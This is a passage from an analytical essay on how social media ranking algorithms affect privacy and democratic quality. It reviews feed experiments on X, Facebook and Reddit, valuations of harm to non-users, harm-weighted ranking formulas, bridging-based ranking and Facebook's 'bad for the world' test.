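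These experiments are also limited by their length, because they lasted between seven weeks and three months, while political loyalties form over years. A much longer experiment would be hard to run, because participants drop out and the platform keeps changing its algorithm.

Simulations can also estimate some of the political effects of feeds. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, modelled the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. The model covers "leaders", meaning politicians and news outlets, and the users who retweeted them. For each month, it estimates which leaders' posts each user saw, based on how often the leaders posted and what similar users had retweeted. It separately estimates how likely the user was to retweet those posts, based on the user's behaviour the month before.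 Pisani and colleagues can therefore simulate a change to the feed without changing users' habits, or the reverse.

One simulation gave everybody a chronological feed. Engagement fell modestly, users spread their attention over more leaders, and the audiences of different political camps overlapped more, in every month studied. An experiment on individuals could not have detected the change in overlap, because overlap is a property of the whole network. Simulations of warning people in advance about manipulation, and of prompting them to think about accuracy, showed hardly any effect on the separation between camps.

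The model takes the leaders' posts as given, so it cannot show politicians becoming calmer under a different feed. It also assumes that users never retweet a leader whom they did not retweet the month before, which excludes the process that Gauthier and colleagues found on X, where the algorithm introduced people to new accounts. Because the model tracks retweets, any effect on beliefs can only be guessed at. The simulated separation between camps correlated only moderately with the real one (0.61).

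### Which measure of democratic quality?

Several of these studies use affective polarization as their main test of political harm. Researchers typically measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and taking the difference. The measure costs little to collect, and researchers can repeat it across countries and years.

The case for using it is that democracy depends on losers accepting defeat, and people who detest the other party have more reason to excuse cheating by their own side and less reason to hand over power peacefully.

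But a voter can loathe a party without wanting to break the rules to stop it, and can still accept that it won. Dislike can also be a sensible response to events. If a party tries to cancel an election, other voters should rate it lower. The gap between a voter's ratings of the two parties can also mislead, because it can shrink even when they think no better of their opponents. Someone who rates their own party at 80 and the other at 30 has a gap of 50. If they become disillusioned and lower their own party to 60, the gap shrinks to 30.

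Affective polarization also changes slowly. On X, opinions about policy and current events shifted but affective polarization did not, so a study that had measured only polarization would have reported no political effect. But Gauthier and colleagues note that it did change when other researchers re-ranked X posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes.

*Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* suggests that digital media may increase perceived rather than actual polarization, and that the parties' views still overlap on substantial issues. If a feed shows mostly the angriest members of the other party, readers may overestimate how extreme its ordinary voters are. That could make compromise harder even if nobody's own views had changed.

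Other measures, such as political knowledge, come closer to particular parts of democratic quality. Researchers can test political knowledge with a quiz, but they have to decide which facts matter, and participants can look up the answers. A good score also does not show that someone can weigh an argument or judge a government's record.

Trust in institutions is harder to interpret because more trust is not always better. Accurate reporting of a minister's bribery scandal should make people trust the minister less, so a rise in trust could mean that a feed had hidden the scandal.

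Researchers can measure turnout from official records instead of relying on what people say they did. But elections are rare, and a feed's effect on turnout may be too small to detect without a very large sample. Turnout is also an imperfect measure of democratic quality, since people may vote because a false story frightened them.

Platforms can measure exposure to reliable news every day, but someone first has to decide which outlets are reliable, and a platform or government with that power could favour friendly outlets. Exposure to an article also does not show that anyone read or believed it. On X, the share of posts from news organisations fell by more than half under the algorithm, but nobody knows how much less informed its users became.

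A feed can also improve democratic quality on some measures and reduce it on others. For example, a feed that spread an accurate report of the bribery scandal might increase knowledge and turnout but reduce trust and widen the gap in feelings between the parties. Whether democratic quality rose or fell overall would then depend on the weight given to each measure.

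## Putting a money value on harm to outsiders

A decision-maker needs a common unit to weigh a gain in engagement against a loss of privacy or democratic quality. Economists usually use money. They ask people how much they would pay to avoid a harm, or how much money would compensate them for it.

Surveys of this kind tend to find that social media is worth a lot to its users. But the usual question leaves out people who stay off a platform, and it can record a benefit even for users who wish the platform did not exist.

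### What consumer surplus leaves out

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to someone minus what they pay for it. Most social media is free, so researchers ask how much they would have to pay a user to give it up for a while. They ask this on the assumption that everyone else stays on the platform. Jiménez-Durán used this approach in a survey of Twitter users.

Imagine a student whose friends plan their evenings on an app. If the app did not exist, the student's well-being would be 0. Using it along with everyone else puts the student at −10, and staying off it while everyone else uses it puts them at −40, because they miss the invitations. The student would therefore want $30 to quit, and an ordinary survey would record a benefit of $30. In fact the app has made the student $10 worse off:

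Value of the app's existence = consumer surplus + effect of the app on someone who stays off it

−10 = 30 − 40

Economists usually set the last term to zero. This is reasonable for most products, since one person's umbrella, for example, does little harm to the neighbours. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that setting it to zero is wrong for social media. They call the student's situation a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer not to exist.

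The trap does not depend on weak self-control. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish content, a user who expects to lose from an app never opens it. Here the student expects to lose from the app but would lose more by leaving, because other people's use has made being off it worse.

A company can also profit from this kind of harm. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Product market traps in social media* that a platform can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use it. They note that people without an account can't see comments on TikTok videos or full threads on X. This is a problem for the view that profit disciplines platforms, because harming outsiders can bring in users.

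### Three questions about TikTok and Instagram

To measure the missing term, Bursztyn and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked about three situations, each lasting four weeks:

1. You deactivate your account and everyone else carries on as before.
2. You deactivate your account, and the researchers also offer money to the other participating students at your university to do the same.
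3. All participating students at your university deactivate their accounts, including you.

The table shows the average answers.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leaving alone (users) | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| 2. Leaving when others may leave too (users) | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| 3. Everyone leaves (users) | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| 3. Everyone leaves (users and non-users) | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

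By the ordinary measure, four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 to the average user. The same users would pay $24 to have the whole campus leave the platform. Putting both figures into the equation gives the effect on someone who stays off TikTok while others use it: −$24 − $55 = −$79. The corresponding effect for Instagram is −$53.

People disagree widely about the value of these apps, which the averages don't show. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence. They would lose nothing in a shutdown, but many of the other users would lose something they like. Among non-users, 83% would pay to have TikTok gone from campus and 56% would pay the same way for Instagram.

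The second situation is harder to interpret because the drop from $55 to $39 combines two effects. Bursztyn and colleagues treat it as a sign that a platform is more useful when more people are on it. But people also miss less by leaving when others leave, which would lower the price.

Users who wished the platform did not exist most often said they still used it because they feared missing out. On Instagram, 76% of them gave this as their main motive, and on TikTok 40% did.

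### How far to trust the answers

People can name any sum in a survey, so the researchers made honesty the best strategy. After a student stated a price, a computer would draw a random offer, and the student would receive it only if it met that price. Suppose a student would quit for $50 but no less. If they say $80 and the offer is $60, they miss a deal worth $10 to them. If they say $30 and the offer is $40, they have to quit for $10 less than their minimum.

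The researchers could not carry out the campus-wide offer so easily. In a draft of the same study, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) report that they promised to go ahead with the deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. Students put the chance of this at about 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely placed a more negative value on the platform, which suggests that doubt did not create the result. Because some students would have kept their accounts even if the deactivation had gone ahead, Bursztyn and colleagues regard their estimates of the harm as lower bounds.

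They also ran the experiment with navigation apps, which they call Maps. Students placed a large positive value on the existence of Maps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without it. Maps should have come out badly too if students disliked technology companies in general or if the wording pushed them towards negative answers, so these explanations are unlikely. The result does not rule out a dislike of social media in particular, for example among students who think that TikTok is bad for their classmates.

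The TikTok result calls for some caution because only 33% of its users said, in a separate question, that they would prefer to live in a world without the app, although 60% had put a negative value on it in the payment question. Some of them may want a month off together with their friends but not want to lose the app for good. The gap runs the other way for Instagram, where 57% of users preferred a world without the app and 46% put a negative value on it.

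Students are also unusual because they live close together and use these apps for much of their social life. Bursztyn and colleagues expect the same kind of harm in other groups, but not in the same amounts, and they suggest that older adults may worry less about missing out. Some of the researchers have founded a company, Nomo, that organises collective breaks from social media, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

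The experiment is good evidence that harm to outsiders can be large enough to turn an apparent benefit into a loss. It mainly measures the harm of social exclusion among classmates. Students asked about a month without TikTok on campus had no particular reason to think about shadow profiles or the quality of an election, and the experiment did not include neighbours who live off campus.

### Harm per advertisement

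To decide about a single post or advertisement, a platform or regulator needs an estimate of harm per exposure, and a value for the whole platform does not help much. *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026) needed such an estimate to simulate auctions that penalise harmful advertisers. It took figures of $1.53 per thousand "spam impressions" and $0.54 per interaction with a targeted advertisement from earlier research, but neither figure measures harm to outsiders.

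The $1.53 comes from *The Cost of Annoying Ads*, by Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2013). They paid 1,223 online workers to sort emails into categories, including spam, and let them stop whenever they liked. Each worker earned 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 cents per email. Some saw annoying advertisements beside the emails, some saw inoffensive ones and some saw blank space. An earlier group had rated the advertisements, and the 21 they found most annoying were all animated.

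Workers who saw no advertisements got through 12.68 more emails than those who saw annoying ones. A pay rise of 0.2 cents per email produced 16.58 more. The pay rise needed to make up for the annoying advertisements is therefore:

0.2 cents × 12.68 / 16.58 = 0.153 cents per email, or $1.53 per thousand

Compared with inoffensive advertisements, the cost of annoying ones was $1.15. (Decision Science News' *Those annoying animated ads may cost more than they are worth* quotes a newspaper account of the 2014 version of the study that gives $1.35 instead of $1.53.)

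So the figure measures the cost of annoyance to the person viewing the page. It does not cover spam, and the website bears some of the cost when visitors leave. It also leaves out the harm an advertisement does when it persuades people. Suppose a scam advertisement reaches a million people and ten of them lose $500 each. The victims lose $5,000, but an annoyance charge would be $1,530, or nothing if the advertisement was not annoying. Goldstein and colleagues warn that the cost may differ for other tasks and for websites that are harder to leave.

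The $0.54 is harder to pin down. Parker and colleagues attribute it to *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2023), which studied whether targeted advertisements lead people to good purchases. In two experiments, each with nearly 500 people, participants visited selected websites and sent in links to the advertisements they saw. The researchers then searched Google for competing products. Later, each participant judged the advertised products, the competing ones and some random ones advertised to other people.

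The advertised products tended to come from worse sellers and to cost more. Jiang, in *Discussion "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"*, reports an average price difference of 8.5% in the first experiment and 25% in the second. After participants learned how good the sellers were, the products from the search gave them slightly more surplus than the advertised ones, and the random products gave them the least.

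The $0.54 is most likely the gap between the advertised products and the searched-for ones. If so, it is a loss only for someone who would otherwise have searched. A targeted advertisement was a benefit compared with a random one. The study also relied on what people said they would buy, and Schnadower Mustri and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to advertisements on social media or phones. The comparison does not put a money value on the tracking that made the targeting possible.

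A much larger study found no measurable cost to users from advertisements. For nine years, Facebook showed no advertisements in the feeds of a random group of users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) asked 53,083 people how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook, and those with and without advertisements gave similar answers. In a 2024 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues ruled out a typical cost of more than about $3.18 a month, or 10% of the $31.95 that people wanted for giving up Facebook. Four of the seven researchers were Meta employees with a financial interest in the company.

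The conflict with Goldstein and colleagues is less clear than it seems. At $1.53 per thousand annoying advertisements, a user would have to see about 70 a day before the cost reached $3.18 a month. Some advertisements may also be useful enough to offset the annoying ones. But the Facebook study used the ordinary question, which asks users about leaving on their own, so it could not have detected harm to anyone else.

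Parker and colleagues had to guess at the harm to outsiders. They converted both figures to a common scale and found that they agreed closely, but this offers little reassurance because both describe costs to viewers. To represent harm to the rest of society, they suggest a scale about three and a half times as large. Under one of their auction designs, this raised the estimated benefit from $52 to $621 a month per advertisement. Most of the higher figure therefore depends on an assumption about harm that nobody has measured, and they describe their overall estimate as illustrative.

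### The objection to pricing civic values

Better studies could improve these numbers, but some critics think no study could put the right money value on privacy or democracy, because their worth is not the sum of what individuals would pay for them.

Part of the problem is that people have different amounts to spend. Suppose a platform can afford to keep reporting on the local council in only one of two towns. In the richer town, 100 residents would each pay €40 for it. In the poorer town, 300 residents would each pay €10. The totals are €4,000 and €3,000, so the richer town keeps its news, although three times as many people lose theirs. Parker and colleagues raise the same concern about letting the victims of harmful advertising bid against the advertisers.

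An economist could correct for this by giving more weight to poorer people's money. If a euro counts double in the poorer town, that town's total rises to €6,000 and the decision reverses. But someone has to judge, on grounds other than the payments, whether a euro should count double there or only 1.2 times.

The estimate also depends on whether the researcher asks what people would pay to prevent a harm or what they would accept to allow it. People's wealth limits what they can pay to stop a company from profiling them, but they can refuse any sum offered for permission. A person who thinks of privacy as a right will find the second question more natural, and may have no price they would accept.

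The other part of the objection is that people judge differently as citizens than as consumers. A party's supporter might pay €50 to keep a false rumour about polling hours circulating among the other side's voters, and adding up private payments would treat that €50 as a benefit. If asked what rules elections should follow, the same person might well say that nobody should spread such rumours. This second answer is a judgement about what is fair to everyone, and having little money at stake does not weaken it.

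The campus experiment blurs this distinction somewhat, because students were valuing a change for everybody. A student who would pay $24 to remove TikTok from campus may have been thinking partly of their classmates. The experiment also shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Measured by payments, students valued getting rid of TikTok nearly five times as much as getting rid of Instagram ($43 against $9). But the shares of students who said they would prefer a world without each app were almost identical, at 57% and 58%. The two questions differed in other ways too, but a regulator would have reason to act on TikTok first only if it relied on the payments rather than these shares.

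### Why refusing to set a price is also a choice

Defenders of pricing reply that a ranking algorithm has to put posts in some order, and that if its formula contains no number for privacy, it in effect prices a loss of privacy at zero. They argue that a critic who refuses on principle to put a price on privacy therefore leaves the platform using a price of zero.

Something similar can happen in political debate. Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, observe that supporters of regulation tend to make ethical and legal arguments while the advertising industry makes economic ones. If only one side brings figures, officials who want figures will use that side's. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection and the Future of Online Advertising* reports Moradi and colleagues' conclusion that the industry's economic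 case relies on selective evidence. It also argues that the US Federal Trade Commission should consider externalities and consumer rights, not only losses that can be priced immediately.

The reply is right that a formula sacrifices any value that has no weight in it and no other protection. But this shows only that privacy and democracy need some protection, which could come from something other than private payments. A poor figure can also make matters worse. A platform that charged advertisers $1.53 per thousand views could claim to have covered the harm their ads do, when it had covered only the annoyance.

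### Minimum standards and deliberative panels

A minimum standard sets a limit that a platform may not cross, however much it would gain. For example, a law could forbid platforms from inferring people's health conditions, or require them to show every local user the correct polling hours. The standard protects rich and poor equally, and nobody has to add up payments.

Minimum standards still involve trade-offs. If a ban on health inferences costs a platform €2 million and prevents 100,000 inferences each year, a legislature that knows this and keeps the ban has decided that preventing each one is worth at least €20. Under a minimum standard, though, elected representatives make this decision and can defend or change it in public.

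A platform also has no reason to do better than the standard requires. Still, a well-chosen standard can achieve a great deal. In the four-value feed discussed earlier, high enough minimums for the omitted values brought the total close to the best possible. But someone has to choose the standard and be able to measure whether the platform meets it, which is feasible for polling hours and much harder for "healthy public discussion".

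Deliberative panels are one way to choose a value. An organiser selects ordinary people by lottery, usually to match the population in age, income and other traits. The panel hears evidence, questions experts from different sides, discusses the matter and makes a recommendation. It could be asked how much revenue a platform should give up to avoid guessing who is ill. Its members would be spending the platform's money rather than their own, so their incomes would affect their answer less, and they would have to give each other reasons.

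Panels are slow and expensive, and the result can depend on who picks the experts and how the panel combines its members' views. Suppose seven of ten members think the platform should give up €5 per user per year, and three who have a stigmatised illness say €200. The average is about €64 and the median is €5. Using the median prevents a few members from dictating the figure, but here it doesn't reflect the views of those with the most to lose. The panel might do better to recommend a ban on inferring that illness and use the €5 for less sensitive traits.

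## The case for writing the missing values into the objective

A platform can add an estimate of harm, whether from a survey, a panel or its own research, to its ranking formula. The algorithm already weighs dozens of predictions for every post. With this extra term, it would give up some engagement to avoid harm, without anyone having to ban anything. Researchers who tested versions of this on real feeds found small improvements in how people feel about their political opponents and mixed effects on engagement.

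### Weights and ceilings

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from each post's score:

Score = predicted engagement − harm weight × estimated harm

The harm weight is how much engagement the platform will give up to avoid one unit of harm. Suppose engagement is the probability that a reader likes or shares a post, and harm is the probability that the post leaves the reader with a false belief about how to vote. Post A is a rumour about polling hours, Post B is a heated but mostly accurate argument about turnout, and Post C is a notice from the election office. The table shows each post's score at four harm weights.

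| Post | Engagement | Harm | Weight 0 | Weight 0.4 | Weight 1 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rumour | 0.30 | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.22 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| B: argument | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.25 | **0.24** | **0.23** | 0.19 |
| C: notice | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.20** |

Post B has 0.05 less engagement and 0.18 less harm than Post A, so it ranks above A once the weight on harm exceeds 0.05 / 0.18, or about 0.28. Replacing B with C loses another 0.05 of engagement but avoids only 0.02 more harm, so C ranks first only when the weight exceeds 2.5. The platform can avoid most of the harm with little loss of engagement, but avoiding the last of it loses nine times as much engagement per unit of harm.

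A money value for harm can be converted into a weight. If the platform earns 2 cents from each like or share, and misleading one reader does 5 cents of damage, the weight is 2.5. If the damage is €1, the weight is 50 and Post C scores highest by a wide margin. But at such a high weight, small errors in the harm estimate matter more than engagement. Overestimating a post's harm by 0.005 would lower its score by 0.25, as much as Post B's entire engagement score.

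The other standard method is to maximise engagement while keeping harm below a ceiling. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) includes such constrained objectives among the ways a designer can trade off the interests of different people. A ceiling implies a value for each unit of harm, even though it seems to avoid setting one.

Suppose the platform has to choose one of the three posts for each of 1,000 readers, and average harm may not exceed 0.11. It does best by showing Post A to half of them and Post B to the other half. If the ceiling rose to 0.12, it could show Post A to about 56 more readers, which would gain 2.8 likes or shares and mislead ten more people. By keeping the ceiling at 0.11, the platform therefore gives up 0.28 of a like or share for each person it avoids misleading, which is the weight at which B overtakes A. Any ceiling between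 0.02 and 0.20 implies that same weight. Below 0.02, the platform must start replacing B with C, and the implied weight jumps to 2.5.

The two methods give different results when conditions change. Suppose the harm from each post doubles in the week before an election. At a harm weight of 0.1, the platform would keep showing Post A to everyone, and average harm would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. Under a ceiling of 0.20, the platform would have to switch more than half of its readers to Post B. A ceiling is therefore better for harms that become intolerable beyond some point, and a weight is better when each unit of harm does about the same damage.

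### Values that belong to the whole audience

Some values cannot be scored one post at a time. Boutilier and colleagues discuss objectives that depend on what users collectively see, while each user cares only about their own feed.

Imagine a town voting on a new dam, with 50 supporters and 50 opponents. One accurate article explains the benefits and another explains the costs. Each reader prefers the article that fits their view, so the algorithm shows it to them. Neither article is harmful, so a harm penalty would change nothing. Yet supporters and opponents have read none of the same articles, which makes it harder for the town to discuss the dam.

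If the platform now shows one supporter the article about costs, that person has an article in common with all 50 opponents. But if half of the opponents had read about the benefits, the same change would achieve nothing, because the supporter would have an article in common with 25 opponents either way. The value of showing this article to this reader depends on what everybody else sees, so no fixed score for the article can capture it.

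Boutilier and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for such separation, or a reward for overlap, to the objective for the whole system. A platform could, for example, measure the overlap between groups each day and adjust a bonus for articles that few people on one side have seen. Overlap is only a proxy for healthy debate, but they expect it to be more practical than modelling the long-term effects on every user. Overlap matters only for some subjects, and they see no problem if fans of electro-house and fans of indie folk never hear each other's music.

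The same is true of privacy, where a platform has to penalise the total leak and not each piece of data separately.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking is meant to build a democratic value into a feed by favouring content that appeals to people who usually disagree. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe its goal as greater understanding and trust between opposing groups, and stress that people can go on disagreeing. They compare bridging to a subsidy that offsets the externality of rewarding divisive behaviour. They write that it is an open question how far bridging conflicts with engagement.

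A simple version is max-min agreement, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose there are equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing readers. One post is approved by 90% of left-wing readers and 10% of right-wing readers, and another by 45% and 40%. The first post has the higher average approval, 50% against 42.5%, but max-min agreement ranks the second post higher because its lowest approval rate in either group is 40%, compared with 10% for the first.

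X uses a more elaborate version for Community Notes, in which users write notes that add context to posts and other users rate them. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title, explains that the algorithm places people on a continuous scale of opinion instead of sorting them into groups. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the ratings:

Rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

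The last term accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint. If only one side likes a note, the algorithm estimates that the note has a large slant and little general helpfulness, and X does not show it publicly.

These methods rely on data about who usually disagrees with whom, so the platform has to learn something about its users' politics. Improving the bridging score can therefore leak more information, and an objective that included both democratic quality and privacy would have to trade one off against the other.

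A platform can avoid this by scoring the text alone. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit that detect qualities such as curiosity and personal stories, and need no information about the reader. According to the paper, combining both approaches is likely to work best. It also reports that users thought political comments were "healthier" when people with different views had responded to them positively.

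### Demoting hostile posts on X

A language model can also find posts to demote. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one to check political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. They classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of them. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

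In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X completed the study. For a week, a browser extension reordered some of their feeds. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced people's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics, which increased exposure by 23%.

At the end of the week, the people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their comparison group, on a scale from 0 to 100 (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.1). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs (confidence interval 0.2 to 4.8). The true effects could therefore be close to zero or about twice the estimates. A 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of similar size, which is a little odd, although the added posts may have differed from those the extension demoted.

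People with fewer hostile posts in their feeds also reported less anger (by about 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by about 4) while scrolling. The survey at the end found no lasting effect on emotions.

Earlier trials, including the one that switched X's algorithm on and off, had mostly found no effect on affective polarization. Those trials changed the order of the whole feed or its mix of sources. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they thought most likely to make people dislike their opponents, which could explain why they found an effect. But they studied people who identified with a party and had politics in their feeds, a few months before an election. They asked about participants' feelings the day after the experiment ended, so the results do not show how long the change would last.

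Time spent, visits, likes and reposts did not change significantly. But people reposted 0.46% of posts when the extension demoted hostile ones, compared with 0.74% in the comparison group. Chance could explain the gap, but a platform would want a larger test before concluding that demotion does not reduce engagement.

### Five algorithms on three platforms

A much longer experiment followed during the 2024 US presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months. They chose three of their five algorithms through a competition and two themselves:

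- Uprank Bridging reordered posts and comments to favour qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also marked down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as news that Texas produced more solar energy than California.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value.
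- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed.

The second algorithm shows how a platform might combine several harms into one number:

Score = constructive qualities − ½ × manipulative qualities − ½ × toxicity

Each part of the formula is an average of scores from Jigsaw's classifiers. A thoughtful post might score 0.6 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.5, and a well-argued but insulting one 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. The formula has no engagement term, so engagement mattered only through the platform's initial selection of posts, which the extension then reordered up to about 50 at a time.

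The table shows the effects of each algorithm. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Bold results are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
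| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Together, the algorithms reduced the polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines people's feelings towards each party with how comfortable they are having friends from it. On the 100-degree scale of feelings alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, which is significant only at the 10% level. The gap averaged about 40 degrees, so this is a small change for any one person. Stray and colleagues point out that it would reverse about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization.

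Part of the reduction in affective polarization seems to have come from people cooling towards their own party. The estimated warming towards the other party and cooling towards one's own are about equal, and neither is statistically significant on its own. A reader who cares about affective polarization as a measure of civility between parties would count only the warming as a clear gain.

The overall result could also be due to chance. The experiment had ten main outcomes. If the algorithms had no effect on any of them and the outcomes were independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be about 40%. All five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, which is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than five separate experiments would provide because the algorithms share a control group. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues is better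 evidence that the effect is real.

Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants used the sites for only a few minutes a day on the computers in the study, so these changes amount to roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X.

The headline figures probably describe only the first two algorithms in the table. They are almost identical to the results Stray and colleagues report for those two, and a simple average of all five gives a rise in time on X of only 0.13 minutes. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the usual definition of bridging, cut time on X by 17%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some changes to X's ranking can reduce hostility and increase use, but not that prosocial ranking in general avoids reducing use.

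**Other outcomes.** People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, such as fewer meaningful connections or more posts that affected them badly. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes algorithms accounted for most of this, perhaps because news can be depressing and people dislike having their assumptions contradicted. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The algorithms had no detectable effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, or beliefs about how much the other party supports it. News knowledge did not improve, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

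Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Participants dropped out at similar rates whichever algorithm they had, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the results may not apply to people who would not keep such an extension for months. They may also be specific to X. Among people who had not used X before the experiment, the estimated reduction in polarization was 0.015 standard deviations and no longer significant, although the estimate is less precise because this group is smaller.

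### What a platform-wide change might add

Both experiments changed feeds only in desktop web browsers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. A platform that adopted one of these algorithms would affect far more of what each person reads.

A platform-wide change would also give politicians, journalists and ordinary users a reason to write calmer posts. Stray and colleagues expect such effects to make the change more powerful than their experiment suggests.

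That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Some effects could go the other way. Users who enjoy political fights might move to a rival site, and writers might learn to satisfy the classifier without becoming less hostile.

To find out, a researcher would have to change the ranking for whole communities and leave others alone. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because browser extensions alter only what each participant sees, and platforms rarely publish their own large experiments. The paper suggests using open networks such as Bluesky, where outsiders can build and modify feeds. Even there, a new feed would have little effect on writers unless a large share of their audience used it.

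### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

Facebook tried adding a harm term in 2020. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, describe experiments that staff called "P(Bad for the World)", with P for probability. Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that posts with large audiences were more likely to be rated bad. Its staff then trained an algorithm to predict these answers and demote posts it expected users to rate bad.

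The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for this fall in visits, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

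The survey question was promising because it asked about effects on the world instead of the reader's own enjoyment. Facebook could have kept the stronger version, which worked, but its staff in effect lowered the harm weight until visits no longer fell. A rule that visits must never fall would limit how much a platform does to avoid harm, however large the harm. In the three-post example, every improvement reduces engagement, so a platform with such a rule would keep showing Post A to everyone.

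Facebook's spokesman, Joe Osborne, disputed that the company decided such questions based on engagement. He said it never made a change to the news feed "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who talked to the reporters had no decision-making authority.

Roose and colleagues also report that in the same month, after the presidential election, Facebook gave more weight to its internal scores for the quality of news publishers. This made mainstream outlets such as CNN more visible and highly partisan pages on both the right and the left less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but an executive said the company had always meant the change to be temporary.

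The episode supports part of the case for changing the objective, since Facebook could make its feed calmer within days by adjusting a number, though it could undo the change just as quickly.

### Every new term is another proxy

One objection is that a harm estimate is itself a proxy, and people will learn to exploit it. If a platform rewards personal stories, a writer can put one in front of an attack on immigrants. If it rewards approval from both sides, a party's supporters can open accounts posing as opponents.

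A classifier can measure the wrong thing even without deliberate manipulation. Stray and colleagues planned to reward nuance, but found that their classifier mostly detected long comments, so they dropped it. If a platform had kept it, writers could have gained readers by padding their posts. The researchers also dropped a profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts. They did not systematically check the language model's predictions of what Republicans and Democrats would value.

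People can also use a harm term against others. Facebook built a tool to demote "hate bait", posts that attract many hateful comments, but applied it only to groups and not to pages. Employees said the policy team had worried about the effect on right-wing publishers. The executive in charge, Guy Rosen, disputed this and argued that people could have reduced a page's reach by filling it with toxic comments.

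Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a fixed proxy sacrifices the values it omits, but this result does not apply if people keep revising the proxy. At each review, the designer works out which values would add the most to total value if given a little more of the shared resource, and puts those in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that total value then rises, provided the reviews are frequent enough.

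In their example, a feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7. Revenue and quality are the scarcest, so the designer starts with a proxy that counts only those two. Without intervention, optimising this proxy would drive the other two to zero. But a designer who reviews the feed regularly will stop when all four values reach 5, which gives the maximum total of 20. If the algorithm overshoots, the designer can switch the proxy to diversity and well-being until the balance returns.

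They also prove that the process reaches the best possible state if the algorithm can hold constant every value outside the current proxy. In the example, this takes two steps. The designer first has the algorithm trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises the total from 16 to 18. The algorithm then trades well-being for quality in the same way, which raises the total to 20.

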